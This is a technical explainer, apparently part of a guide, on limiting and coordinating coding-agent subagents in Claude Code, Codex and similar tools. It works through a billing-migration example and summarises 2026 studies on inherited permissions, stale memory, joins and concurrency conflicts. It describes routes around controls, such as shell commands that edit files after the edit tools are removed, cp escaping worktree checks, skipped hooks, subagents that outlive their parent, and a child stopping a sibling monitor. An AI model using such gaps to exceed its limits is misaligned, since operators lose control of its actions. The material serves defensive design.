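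A parent cannot give this approval in the user's place. Claude Code lets agents message each other, but these messages do not count as the user's answer to a pending request.

In an unattended Codex run, an action that needs a new approval fails, and Codex reports the error to the parent. This prevents the unapproved action but can leave B's migration half finished.

### What can still narrow a child

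Claude Code offers three other controls, and they work even where it ignores the child's mode:

- A tool list in the child's file, either of tools it may use or of tools it may not. Leaving out the tool that starts agents also prevents the child from delegating.
- A deny rule in the settings, which blocks particular commands, such as pushing code to a shared server. It applies to the main conversation and all its children.
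- A hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs at certain points, such as before each tool call. The script can inspect the call and block it. A hook in the child's file runs only for that child.

The differences matter when one child needs a narrower limit than the others. If someone adds `git push` to a child's list of forbidden tools, Claude Code removes the child's entire shell. A deny rule blocks only that command, but also blocks it for the parent. To block one command for only one child, the company needs a hook.

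Anthropic's example is a child that may only read from a database. Before each shell command runs, the hook checks it for SQL keywords that change data, such as UPDATE, and blocks the command if it finds one. This would suit child A if the logs were in a database. However, the hook has to recognise every harmful command from its text, and a query that appears only to read may call a stored function that writes. A database account without write permission would be safer, because the database would reject the write.

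Hooks and lists can also fail without stopping the child. On macOS and Linux, a hook script blocks nothing unless the file is executable. If the user has not marked the project folder as trusted, Claude Code skips the hooks in that project's agent files but still runs the child. For agents installed from a plugin, it ignores hooks and permission modes set in the agent's file. It also ignores misspelled field names without reporting an error, so misspelling `disallowedTools` leaves the child with the tools that field was meant to remove. The company should test the limit by asking A to make a harmless change that the limit forbids.

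### Removing a tool without removing the effect

A subagent without the Edit and Write tools can still change files through shell commands if it has Bash. Anthropic says this about its own example of a code reviewer. The setting that gives a subagent persistent memory also automatically turns Read, Write and Edit back on so that the subagent can maintain its notes.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured which outcomes an agent can bring about by any available route. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and examined three coding agents in 13 configurations by running experiments and inspecting the source code. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of participants (agents, the user or automated reviewers) that could achieve it.

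An agent scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute. Its overall score is the average:

a(p) = (1/599) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest group that includes participant p, can achieve outcome x, and has no unnecessary members. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent could achieve 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, so its score was (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. With full access, it could achieve all 599 alone and scored 1.

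The clearest failure of a tool restriction was in OpenCode, another coding agent. Its Build configuration is for making changes, while its Plan configuration bars the main agent from ordinary use of the file-editing tool. Both could bring about the same 537 outcomes, and in each case one agent was enough, which gave both a score of 0.896. Plan kept an unsandboxed shell and could also delegate to children that could edit files. Every type of child that Chen and colleagues examined in OpenCode also scored 0.896, including Explore, which is meant for looking through code.

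Google's Gemini CLI shows that a restriction can work when it covers enough routes. Its planning mode removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Investigator, one of its specialised subagents, could only read and scored at most 0.115.

In Codex, children scored the same as their parent. The audit used source code from August 2026, so it also supports the inheritance rule in OpenAI's earlier documentation. Chen and colleagues use the term "replication" for giving a child the same permissions as its parent. The child can then do everything the parent can, and no one else has to approve its actions. Splitting the billing migration among three such children would therefore add three places where a mistake could happen without adding a check.

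The scores weight all 599 outcomes equally and measure what is possible rather than what agents tend to do. They also count the user as a real check, even if the user approves everything. Given how often people accept these requests, the score of 0.764 probably overstates how safe the approval mode is.

Chen and colleagues also found ways around the checks on individual commands in Codex and OpenCode. Codex's sandbox still protected files outside the workspace from an agent acting alone, but OpenCode had no sandbox. For child B, which needs a shell, a sandbox is a better main limit than a list of forbidden commands.

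### Inherited memory and control over other children

Permissions are only part of what a child can inherit. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, propose three rules for systems in which agents start other agents:

1. An agent may stop another only if it has permission to stop agents and is either the other's parent or the main agent.
2. A child may read only the part of its parent's memory that its inheritance setting allows, which may be all, some or none of it.
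3. A child may use only the resources assigned to its role.

The third rule is stricter than attenuation because it limits the child to what its role needs. A child that reads logs should not have a payment tool, even if its parent has one.

Cai and colleagues tested the rules on three open-source frameworks. OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, violated every rule. Whatever their role, its subagents could receive the parent's full chat history and almost all the tools. A subagent could also stop a sibling, which would be serious if the sibling's job was to monitor the others. The failures recurred with models from five other vendors, so changing the model would not have fixed them.

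The other two frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, gave children a narrower starting prompt and had no long-lived child sessions that could stop a sibling. Cai and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing features rather than deliberate security design. Neither framework tied a child's tools to its role. In all three frameworks, a child did not automatically receive corrections made to the parent after the child had started. If child C starts with a bad list and the company then corrects the parent, C may keep paying the accounts on the old list.

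Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes each child's permissions when it starts and checks every tool call against them. A parent could not register a permission it lacks. For memory, they suggest labelling each part of the parent's context and copying only the parts that suit the child's role. This depends on accurate labels, a problem they leave to future work. A shared log would record later corrections, and the child would check it before acting. They note that a model may still respond badly to the log, so in the stronger version the runtime does the check and rejects any action based on outdated information.

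An ordinary subagent in Claude Code starts without the parent's conversation, though it usually loads the project's instruction files. A fork copies the parent's whole conversation and gets exactly the same tools, without the usual filters. Since version 2.1.302, Claude can start forks on its own by default. A fork saves money when a subagent needs the same background as its parent, because it can reuse text the model has already processed. But the copied conversation may include conclusions the parent has since abandoned.

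### Acting on an outdated conclusion

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, measured what happens when a child inherits such conclusions. In one example, the child has a list of purchases and must find the category with the highest spending. Groceries total $70 and dining $115. An old note lists groceries as the highest, which was true before the last dining purchases, and a newer note correctly lists dining. The child can always work out the answer from the purchases, so missing information cannot explain a wrong answer.

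The experiment compared three ways of starting a child agent. A fresh child saw only the evidence. One with a curated handoff also saw the correct note. One with full inheritance saw the evidence, the correct note and between 1 and 32 copies of an outdated note. The table gives accuracy for four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, and its last column shows full inheritance with 32 copies of the outdated note. Chance accuracy was 25%.

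| Model size (parameters) | Fresh | Curated handoff | Full inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model did 19 points worse with full inheritance than with a fresh start. For the smallest model, the benefit of the correct note and the harm from the outdated ones cancelled out. The two larger models mostly ignored the outdated notes. Hu and Ramachandran call the vulnerable middle range of model sizes a "danger band".

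To check whether the prompt's length caused the harm, they replaced the outdated notes with neutral text of the same length. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then did better than with a fresh start. Letting it reason before answering did not remove the harm, but putting the outdated notes first did.

Thirty-two copies of a wrong note is an extreme case, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with a single copy than with a fresh start. The researchers wrote those notes, but in another test the parent model wrote them. It reached a conclusion, received more data and wrote a correction, and the child inherited its notes. One copy of the outdated note was enough to harm the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and with 32 copies it did 43 points worse than a fresh child. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models showed no significant harm.

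The larger models had the correct note to compare with the old one. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note and left 32 outdated copies beside the evidence, accuracy fell to 10% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both could have recalculated the answer, but they nearly always copied the wrong conclusion. This test is closer to a common risk in delegation, where a parent agent passes on an error it has not yet found.

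The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters and ran only part of the tests, so the results do not establish how often the much larger models behind Claude Code and Codex make this mistake. On two sets of more realistic questions, no model did significantly worse with full inheritance than with a fresh start, though the curated handoff still beat full inheritance by 10 and 7 percentage points. That comparison favours curation, because the researchers knew which note was correct and a real parent may lack that information. If the parent treats A's list of 3,000 accounts as correct, it will select that list and pass it to C.

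It is therefore worth giving C the evidence behind the list and asking it to check a few accounts before paying anyone. In Claude Code, the parent can also send a correction while C is running, and C should treat it as part of its instructions. But C may issue more credits before it reads the correction, so the payment tool should also reject the withdrawn list.

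## Join points that keep subagents from outliving their task

The parent often lacks information about whether child C is still running, which it needs to correct C or count what C has paid out. A parent that starts a child in the background can report success and end while the child goes on sending emails. Structured concurrency, a rule from programming languages, prevents this by making the parent wait at a join point, so that no child keeps running after the part of the program that started it has ended.

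### Starting a child with and without a join

Most programming languages let a program start a second activity and carry on immediately. A parent might start B and C like this:

```
start(migrate_database)       # child B
start(notify_customers)       # child C
report("billing job finished")
```

The last line runs immediately, whether or not B and C have finished. If these lines are inside a function called `run_billing_job`, a caller can't tell whether anything is still running when it returns unless they read its code and the code of every function it uses.

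In 2018 the programmer Nathaniel J. Smith, writing as njs, in *Notes on structured concurrency*, compared such commands to `goto`, which let early programs jump to any line. Edsger Dijkstra had argued in the late 1960s that `goto` made programs hard to understand, because control could leave any piece of code at any point. Language designers replaced it with loops and function calls, which have one way in and one way out. The essay proposes the same change for background tasks, and credits Martin Sústrik's earlier article on structured concurrency among its influences. In Trio, Smith's library for Python, a program can start a task only inside a block called a nursery:

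```
open group:
    b = group.start(migrate_database)
    c = group.start(notify_customers)
# B and C have both ended here
report(b.result, c.result)
```

If the parent reaches the end of the block early, it waits there for its children to finish. If a child fails with an error that it doesn't handle, the block cancels the other children and any tasks they started, waits for them all to stop, and then raises the error in the parent. If the parent doesn't handle the error either, it passes to the parent's own parent in the same way.

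For every child and parent, this gives:

end(child) ≤ end(parent)

The induction used to prove that authority cannot grow along a chain of delegations also works here. If C starts helpers in a block of its own, C cannot end before they do, and the parent cannot end before C. When the outermost block ends, nothing in the tree is still running. The proof again depends on a complete record, because a command that C launches outside any block can keep running after the outermost block ends.

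### What the parent knows after a join

B and C can make no more changes once the block has ended. The harness can then withdraw C's payment token, add up the credits in the ledger and compare B's new database with the old one. If the harness checked while a child was still running, the child could change something just after the check.

The parent also finds out about every failure. According to njs, most frameworks drop an error in a background task unless the programmer has written code to catch it. On the blog Made of Bugs, nelhage gives a Python example in which a background thread fails, but the main program carries on, prints "All done, exiting!" and ends with the exit code for success. If the billing job worked this way, a monitoring tool that reads only exit codes would record a success even though B had failed.

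With all the results in one place, the parent can accept or reject the work as a whole, perhaps after a second model has reviewed it. The parent can reject only work that has not yet taken effect, such as edits to a separate copy of the files or emails still in a queue.

### B fails after C has sent 120 emails

Suppose B and C run in the same block, and C's emails also tell customers that billing has moved to a new system. C has sent 120 of the 300 when the migration fails.

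1. B ends with an error, and the harness asks C to stop.
2. C is waiting for the mail server to confirm email 121. That request has already left, and cancelling C does not recall it.
3. C reaches a point where it checks for cancellation. It records 120 confirmed emails and one with an unknown outcome, and stops.
4. The block ends, and the parent receives B's error and C's record.

Cancellation prevents 179 of the 180 emails that C had not yet confirmed. The 120 customers have already received an incorrect email, but the parent can at least identify them.

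Step 3 can be delayed because a cancellation takes effect in a Trio task only at certain operations, called checkpoints, and the block then waits for the task to clean up. In an agent, the gap between two tool calls is a natural checkpoint. This works well if C makes one call per email, but if C writes a script that sends all 300 and runs it as a single shell command, the next checkpoint comes after the last email. The harness could kill the script, but it might then have no record of which email the script had reached. A better bulk-email tool would check for cancellation before each message and save its progress as it goes.

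Cleanup also needs a time limit. B might need a minute to close the database properly, but if the company gives the whole job 20 seconds to stop, B must finish within that time. The harness should cancel children at the same time. If twenty children each take 30 seconds to clean up, stopping them one after another would take ten minutes, but stopping them together would take only 30 seconds.

Stopping C makes sense because its emails depend on B's success. If the emails mentioned only the credits, C could continue. njs notes that programmers can define blocks with other policies, such as one that restarts a failed child. Restarting A is harmless because it only reads logs, but restarting C from the top of its list would email 120 people twice unless the mail tool detects duplicates.

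The company could also avoid the problem by putting B in one block and C in a second block that starts only if B succeeds. Less of the work would run in parallel, but a small delay in finishing the emails seems acceptable.

### Typed results and reporting exactly once

A join collects whatever the children report, and agents usually report in prose. If C reports that it notified most of the customers, the parent can't tell which ones. A typed return value sets the format of the report in advance. For example, C might have to return the account number, credit identifier and email status for each account.

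Codex has an experimental tool that does this for batches of similar tasks. As OpenAI describes it, Codex reads a table, starts one worker subagent per row and waits for the whole batch. The caller can supply a schema that lists the fields each worker must return. Each worker must call a reporting tool exactly once, and if it exits without doing so, Codex marks its row with an error. By default, each worker has 30 minutes to finish. The final table keeps each original row next to its result, status and last error, so a failed subtask still appears in the output.

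The company could run C this way, with one row per customer. If 290 rows succeed and ten show errors, the parent knows which ten to investigate. But a worker whose row shows an error for a missing report may have sent the email and crashed before reporting it. Reporting exactly once therefore doesn't guarantee sending exactly once, and rerunning the ten rows could produce duplicates. Allowing an "unknown" status alongside "sent" and "not sent" would help, as would checking the mail server's log before retrying.

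An answer can also have the right type and still be false. A list of 3,000 account numbers has the same type as a list of 300, and a worker can report an email as sent when it never sent one. The harness carries out the tool calls, so it can fill in fields such as the email's identifier from its own records rather than from what the model writes.

### Waiting in Codex and Claude Code

For ordinary subagents, OpenAI states that Codex waits until all requested results are available and then returns one combined response. But Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, inspected Codex's code and found that results arrive one at a time and that the main agent can resume work when one arrives. The main agent could start using A's list while B is still moving the database, which saves time but lets it act before it has seen all the results.

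In Claude Code, a foreground subagent blocks the main conversation until it finishes, which amounts to a join. By default, though, subagents run in the background while the main conversation continues, and their results arrive as notifications in later turns. In an ordinary interactive session, Claude cannot choose to wait for most subagents unless the user turns off fork mode, the feature that lets Claude start copies of the conversation. The setting closest to structured concurrency disables all background tasks, so Claude waits for its subagents but also cannot run shell commands in the background.

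According to Anthropic, Claude waits for the notification before reporting a background subagent's results. This makes the report more reliable, but the parent agent can still make other changes while it waits.

Claude Code passes errors up to the parent, though with varying detail. If an API error ends a background subagent, the parent receives the error and the subagent's last output. If a rate limit or server error cuts off a foreground subagent that has already written some text, the parent gets that text with a note that the task is unfinished. If the foreground subagent has made only tool calls, the parent gets just the error. C could easily return only an error after sending 120 emails, since it sends them through tool calls. If the parent takes the error to mean nothing happened, it will start again with the first customer.

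### Orphaned subagents

In an interactive terminal session, a Claude Code subagent waits for any subagents it started in the background before it finishes. In unattended runs and in programs built on Anthropic's SDK, it waits only for those in the foreground. A background subagent can then become an orphan, which means it keeps running after its parent has ended and reports to the main conversation instead.

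Trio allows something similar, but with tighter limits. A parent can pass its own block to a child, and the child can start a task there that outlives the child. The parent has to do this explicitly, and the task still has to end before the parent's block does.

A background subagent in Claude Code can also leave a shell command running after its turn ends, and Claude Code notifies the subagent when the command finishes. If B starts copying the database this way, B's turn may end before the copy finishes, so the parent can't conclude from B being idle that the database has stopped changing.

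Sema Code, an open framework for coding agents, stops a whole tree with one shared signal. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, explain, the main agent and its subagents keep separate histories and tool results but share one abort controller. Subagents cannot start more subagents, so the tree has only two levels. The runtime handles an interruption at four points:

- after the model has proposed tool calls but before any of them starts, when it fills in placeholder results so that later API requests remain valid
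- just before each call, when it skips the call
- during a call, when it distinguishes a general stop from a user's refusal of that action
- after the calls finish and before the model's next step, when it discards unfinished results and ends the loop

A single signal shared by every agent works for abandoning the job, but it can't stop C while letting B finish safely. Sema Code also moves a shell command that exceeds its time limit into the background rather than killing it. This preserves the output of a long test run, but the command can keep changing things after the call's time limit has passed. To stop the job completely, the runtime must also stop the commands it moved to the background. Wang and colleagues used the framework in two products but did not benchmark its individual mechanisms, so they don't report how reliably the signal stops a tree of agents.

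The parent's machine may crash before it sends the signal. As a backup, C's permission can expire unless the parent keeps renewing it. The one-hour limit in C's scope is too long for this, because C can pay 300 customers in half an hour at ten a minute. A permission that lasts a few minutes would stop an orphaned C much sooner.

In Claude Code, a later message can restart a subagent that Claude has stopped. If the user stopped it, Claude Code blocks such messages until the user resumes it. Users can therefore keep a subagent stopped by stopping it themselves rather than asking Claude to do it.

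### How often joins go wrong in coding tasks

Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, once with parallel subagents and once without. Most tasks involved writing or extending large programs, and 100 were smaller bug fixes for comparison. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800.

Subagents made the agents more expensive and usually slower. Each product used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), and average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Claude Code's success rate fell by 11.9 percentage points with subagents, while Codex's rose by 2.3 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. On the benchmark with the largest tasks, however, Claude Code solved six of 28 with subagents and two without.

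Annotators then read all 1,062 runs that had subagents enabled and found at least one coordination failure in 650 of them (61%). Some runs had several, so the failures in the table total 804.

| Type of failure | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents interfere with shared files or a shared environment | 267 | 33.2% |
| The main agent divides the work badly | 229 | 28.5% |
| Work starts, ends or joins the result at the wrong time | 166 | 20.6% |
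| Agents lack or lose necessary information | 75 | 9.3% |
| A subagent fails and nobody takes over its work | 42 | 5.2% |
| The main agent does not monitor progress | 25 | 3.1% |

Of the 166 timing failures, 128 were subagents that stopped before finishing. Only nine were missing joins, where a parent did not wait for implementation work. In seven more, changes entered the program after the main agent had checked it, and a join before the check would prevent this.

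Waiting for subagents can itself cause the problem, as one Kimi Code run shows. The agent had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and waited for the whole batch. It had assumed a limit of two hours per subagent, far more than the time left. Two subagents reported success within ten minutes, but the main agent didn't use their work because it was still waiting for the others. The deadline then ended the run and the 18 remaining subagents. The resulting program lacked several commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

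A nursery would also have waited for the subagents, so a join needs a deadline earlier than the parent's. The main agent had 22.5 minutes left when it delegated. If it had reserved eight for putting the program together, the nursery would have cancelled any unfinished subagents after 14.5 minutes. The main agent could then have written the most important missing commands itself.

Five of the 18 cancelled subagents had already written source files to the shared workspace without reporting that they had finished. With C, similar unreported changes could be emails and credits.

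The other two kinds of management failure were often less damaging. In one Claude Code run, a rate limit interrupted a subagent that was looking for bugs, and the main agent neither restarted it nor checked for bugs itself. The program still passed 147 of 148 tests. In another, the main agent finished its program and then began a ten-minute wait for a subagent it no longer needed. The run ended before the main agent could give a final answer, but the program passed all 39 tests.

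The main agent also had little time to inspect work after the last join. In the median Claude Code run with subagents, the last subagent ended at the very end of the run, compared with 83% of the way through for Codex. Some of Claude Code's late subagents were reviewers, but the main agent had little time to act on what the last ones found.

Each task ran only once per setting, and the annotators could see the test results when they looked for failures. These were coding tasks, so the frequencies also don't measure how often a late subagent would send an email or make a payment.

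### Joins written in code

In all three products, a model decides during the run when to start subagents and what each should do. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that ordinary code should control the order of steps wherever the structure of the task is known, and call a model only for judgement or writing. Their main argument is that small errors add up. If a model makes the right decision about the next step 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets 50 decisions in a row right with probability

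0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Agents can correct some of their mistakes, so this probably overstates the risk. But a simple loop will collect all 300 results every time, so there is little reason to leave that to a model.

In this design, each agent is a function that returns a typed value. Qi and colleagues describe a program that starts one reviewer for each changed file, waits for them all, then uses code to remove duplicate findings and sort the rest by severity. If a reviewer stalls or returns a malformed answer, the program can retry it, pass the file to a stronger model, or record the file as unreviewed. For the billing migration, the code could retry A freely but would have to record C's interrupted accounts as unknown until someone checked them.

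Their evidence comes from a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. Their agent succeeded on 86.8% of tasks with at most 15 steps, compared with 72.1% for a leaderboard entry that used the same model and up to 100 steps. This result supports giving code more control in general, but the evaluation did not test joins between subagents.

Claude Code's results in the study by Li and colleagues suggest that putting the joins in code isn't enough. In the version they tested, Claude writes a script that schedules the subagents and specifies where their work joins. Claude Code still had the largest overall drop in solved tasks, and about 40% of its coordination failures came from starting too many subagents or giving them too much to do. The script can guarantee that the parent waits, but the model that writes it also chooses how much work to wait for. For a planned job like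 the billing migration, the company can fix the number of children, the deadline for each block and the rule that C starts only after B succeeds itself, rather than leaving those choices to the model.

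## Keeping parallel subagents' changes apart

A join point controls when children end, but it doesn't stop them from interfering with each other while they run. If A and B run at the same time and both change the same file, either can destroy the other's work without making a mistake. Database engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, but their methods rely on jobs finishing in milliseconds, and an agent's job can take minutes or hours.

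### A lost update in the billing configuration

Suppose the logs child A needs will soon expire, so the company also lets A extend how long the service keeps them. That setting is in `billing.yaml`, which also contains the database address B has to change.

| Step | Action | Database in the file | Logs kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the file | Old | 7 days |
| 2 | B reads the file | Old | 7 days |
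| 3 | B writes the whole file back with the new address | New | 7 days |
| 4 | A writes the whole file back with the longer period | Old | 90 days |

A's copy still contained the old address, so A's write erased B's change, an error known as a lost update. Both children report success, but the billing service goes on using the old database.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really errors of this kind. Agents are especially prone to them because the model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a file and writing it. A tool call takes only milliseconds, so other agents can change the file several times in that gap.

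A simple defence is to reject a write if the file has changed since the child read it. Child A would then get an error at step 4, read the file again and change only the log setting. Yang and colleagues suggest that the error should also describe the conflicting change, because telling the agent only to retry does not help it adapt. But this check covers only the file being written, and a child can also go wrong because of something it read elsewhere.

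### Isolation levels

Databases group reads and writes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. An isolation level specifies how much concurrent transactions can affect each other. The table is based on *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein, Gray and colleagues, 1995).

| Isolation level | What a transaction reads | Lost update | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|
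| Read committed | Whatever others have committed by the time of each read | Possible | Possible |
| Snapshot isolation | The data as it stood when the transaction began | Prevented | Possible |
| Serializable | Data consistent with running the transactions one after another | Prevented | Prevented |

Snapshot isolation prevents lost updates because the database cancels one of two overlapping transactions if both wrote the same item. Write skew gets past this check because the two transactions write different items. For example, B might start two helpers to update two billing servers, with the rule that at least one server must stay on. Let x and y be 1 when the servers are on. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the dangerous order of events, where r₁[x] means that transaction 1 reads x and w₁[x] that it writes x:

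r₁[x] r₁[y] r₂[x] r₂[y] w₁[x] w₂[y]

Each helper sees that both servers are on and turns off its own. Either action would have been fine alone, but together they leave x = y = 0.

*TOKI* (2026) tested this on the database PostgreSQL with 30 runs of two writers. Write skew occurred every time under read committed and snapshot isolation, and never under serializable isolation, which cancelled one of the writers. Serializable isolation leads to more cancelled work, and some databases don't offer it. Amazon's Aurora DSQL has only snapshot isolation, and *Aurora DSQL* (2026) recommends designing tables so that transactions which could break a rule together must write the same row. For instance, both helpers could be required to update a count of running servers, so that the database would detect the conflict and cancel one of them.

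### Dividing the files in advance

The simplest way to isolate the children is to give each one different files, as Anthropic advises, and to leave tasks that share files to a single session. In the billing migration, only B would be allowed to edit `billing.yaml`, and A would have to ask for the log setting. This prevents the lost update, provided the parent knows beforehand which files each child will need.

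It does not prevent errors that come from reading. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on Kubernetes, which runs software across a cluster of machines. A repair agent had to find every service running a faulty image and restore the correct one. Meanwhile, a release agent had to create a trial copy (a canary) of a service named geo.

1. The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the faulty image, including geo.
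2. The release agent reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one.
3. The release agent creates the canary with that image.
4. The repair agent fixes the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. The repair agent's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside its task. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the correct image. This problem is called write skew. Dividing the work differently would not have helped, because the two agents already wrote to different things.

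### A worktree for each child

A Git worktree is a separate working directory that has its own files and branch but shares the repository's history with the original directory (the main checkout). In Claude Code, adding `isolation: worktree` to a child's definition file gives the child a temporary worktree each time it runs. If the child changes nothing, Claude Code deletes the worktree afterwards. Otherwise, the changes stay there for someone to merge.

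By default, the new branch starts from the main version on the remote server. If the parent has prepared the configuration in commits it hasn't pushed, B starts without them. A setting makes worktrees start from the current local commit instead.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies four checks to keep an isolated child out of the main checkout:

- It blocks the file-editing tools from changing files there.
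- It blocks shell commands whose working directory is there, or whose working directory it can't verify.
- It blocks commands that redirect Git there, for example with `git -C`.
- It blocks commands when it can't tell from their text whether any Git operation stays inside the worktree.

For PowerShell commands, Claude Code checks only the working directory. None of its checks tracks which files a command writes, so a child in its worktree can still overwrite the main `billing.yaml` with `cp`. The checks prevent common accidents, but keeping a determined or hijacked child out of the main checkout requires a sandbox.

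Permissions granted in one worktree can also apply in others. If the user tells Claude Code during one worktree session not to ask again about a shell command, it normally saves that answer for the main checkout and every other worktree of the repository.

### Merging the copies

Fork-and-merge means giving each child a copy and combining the results later. Git compares both children's files with the version they started from. In `billing.yaml`, B changed the address and A changed the log setting, so Git can keep both changes if they are far enough apart in the file. If both children changed the same line, Git reports a conflict and somebody has to choose.

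Git detects merge conflicts by comparing text, so it can miss edits that are incompatible in meaning. Yang and colleagues describe one agent that writes code calling a function named `f_A` while another renames the function to `func_A`. The edits are in different files, so they merge without a conflict, but the program is broken. Tests after the merge should catch this error, though they would miss the canary unless one of them checked for it.

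Lyu and colleagues compare fork-and-merge to read committed, the weakest level in the table. This seems to slightly understate Git's isolation, because each child reads from a fixed copy and Git reports overlapping edits. That is closer to snapshot isolation, although both levels allow write skew.

Separate worktrees still help in practice. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), Geng and Neubig tested CAID, a system in which a manager agent works out which parts of a program depend on others and assigns the parts that are ready. Each worker runs the relevant tests before submitting its branch. If the merge fails, the same worker brings the latest main version into its own worktree and resolves the conflict there.

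Geng and Neubig compared this with a single agent and with workers sharing one directory. The manager told those workers to stay out of each other's files. The table gives percentage scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5. PaperBench tasks involve reproducing a research paper's code, and Commit0-Lite tasks involve writing Python libraries.

| Benchmark | One agent | Shared directory | Separate worktrees |
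|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

On PaperBench, where the division of work is less obvious, the group did slightly worse than a single agent when it relied on instructions alone. With worktrees, CAID took 15% longer than the single agent on PaperBench and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite. It cost about two and four times as much, respectively. Workers can write code simultaneously, but the manager merges their branches one at a time. Going from four workers to eight on Commit0-Lite lowered the score.

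### What a worktree leaves shared

A worktree gives a child its own copy of the files under version control, but not its own database, cloud resources, accounts or network. Projects often keep database passwords in a `.env` file that Git ignores, and Claude Code can copy such files into every new worktree. A and B would then have separate copies of the password to the same live database.

Subagents on the same machine can still share files. Li and colleagues attributed 54 of the 804 coordination failures in their study to a shared environment. In one run, two subagents each deleted and recreated the folder `/tmp/t1` for their own tests, so one carried on with the other's test data. In another, a subagent replaced the system's Git program, and later commands in that run used the replacement.

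A container with its own filesystem would prevent both, and B could practise the migration on a copy of the database. But the company can't copy its payment provider, and Lyu and colleagues note that a live cluster often can't be copied either. Children that work on such systems need a way to coordinate their changes as they make them.

### Why locks and restarts suit agents badly

Databases have two classic ways to make transactions serializable. Under two-phase locking, a transaction takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps the locks until it commits. Other transactions can read an item under a shared lock but can't write it. Under optimistic concurrency control, transactions take no locks and keep their writes in a private buffer, much like Cordon's shadow copy. Before a transaction commits, the database checks whether another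 transaction has changed anything it read, and restarts it if so.

Lyu and colleagues give three reasons why both methods work badly for agents:

- An agent's run is long. Locks that a database transaction holds for milliseconds can block other agents for minutes, and a restart discards minutes of paid work.
- Agents read far more than they need, such as a whole code repository, so their locks and checks cover many irrelevant items. Two agents can easily hold read locks on items that the other wants to write. Neither can continue, which is a deadlock.
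- Agents often have to see an effect before choosing the next step. An agent that debugs a cluster must apply a change and watch what happens, which it can't do if the change is waiting in a buffer. Locking allows immediate changes, but breaking a deadlock then means undoing them on a live system.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, a 2026 study of 900 GPT-4o sessions, is more favourable to locks and recommends them where a wasted model call is worse than a missed contribution. Its runtime takes the lock before an operation reads anything and drops the operation if the lock is unavailable. This avoids much of the waste Lyu and colleagues describe, but some of the work never gets done, which is acceptable for an optional comment but not for B's migration.

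The same study found a gap in snapshot isolation that affects child A. The study's runtime checked for conflicts only when an agent wrote something. In 3% of sessions with an agent that only read and sorted information, that agent's decisions reached other agents without a check. If A only reads logs and passes a list to C, a check on writes would not detect that the logs had changed after A read them.

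### How CoAgent works

CoAgent, the runtime that Lyu and colleagues built, tells an agent about a conflict and lets it repair its own work. Every tool call goes through the runtime, and every tool declares which objects it reads and writes. The runtime ranks the agents before they start, and aims for the result they would have produced by running one after another in that order. It follows three rules:

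1. A read includes changes by earlier-ranked agents but hides those by later-ranked ones. The runtime answers from a saved copy or recorded output where it can. Otherwise, it temporarily undoes the later-ranked agents' changes.
2. A write takes effect at once. If it arrives after a write by a later-ranked agent, the runtime puts the two in the right order.
3. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the runtime notifies the later-ranked agent, which decides whether its work needs repair.

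For the second rule, suppose a credit setting is €10. The first-ranked agent will set it to €20, and the second-ranked agent will add €5. If the second-ranked agent writes first, the setting becomes €15. When the first-ranked agent's write arrives, the runtime undoes the addition, sets the value to €20 and adds the €5 again, giving €25. If the second-ranked agent had set the value to €15 rather than adding €5, the runtime would leave it at €15, because in ranked order that write would replace the €20 anyway.

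Notifications go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If each responds to the other's changes, both numbers keep shrinking. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and stops, and the second sets y to 2.

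Before writing, each tool saves what it needs to undo the write. CoAgent holds actions that can't be undone, such as payments and external emails, until every earlier-ranked agent has committed. If C were ranked last, it could not issue a credit until A and B had finished, so there would be little reason to start C earlier.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final result is serializable under three assumptions. First, each agent must succeed when the agents run one at a time, in any order. Second, agents must act only through tools that declare their effects correctly, and must read each notification before their next action. Third, a notified agent must correctly judge what to repair. The third assumption makes the guarantee depend on the model's judgement, which a spending cap or a lock does not. The first rules out starting C alongside A, because C needs the list that A supplies. Lyu and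 colleagues also state their goal for independent agents rather than for one parent's subagents.

### Tests of CoAgent

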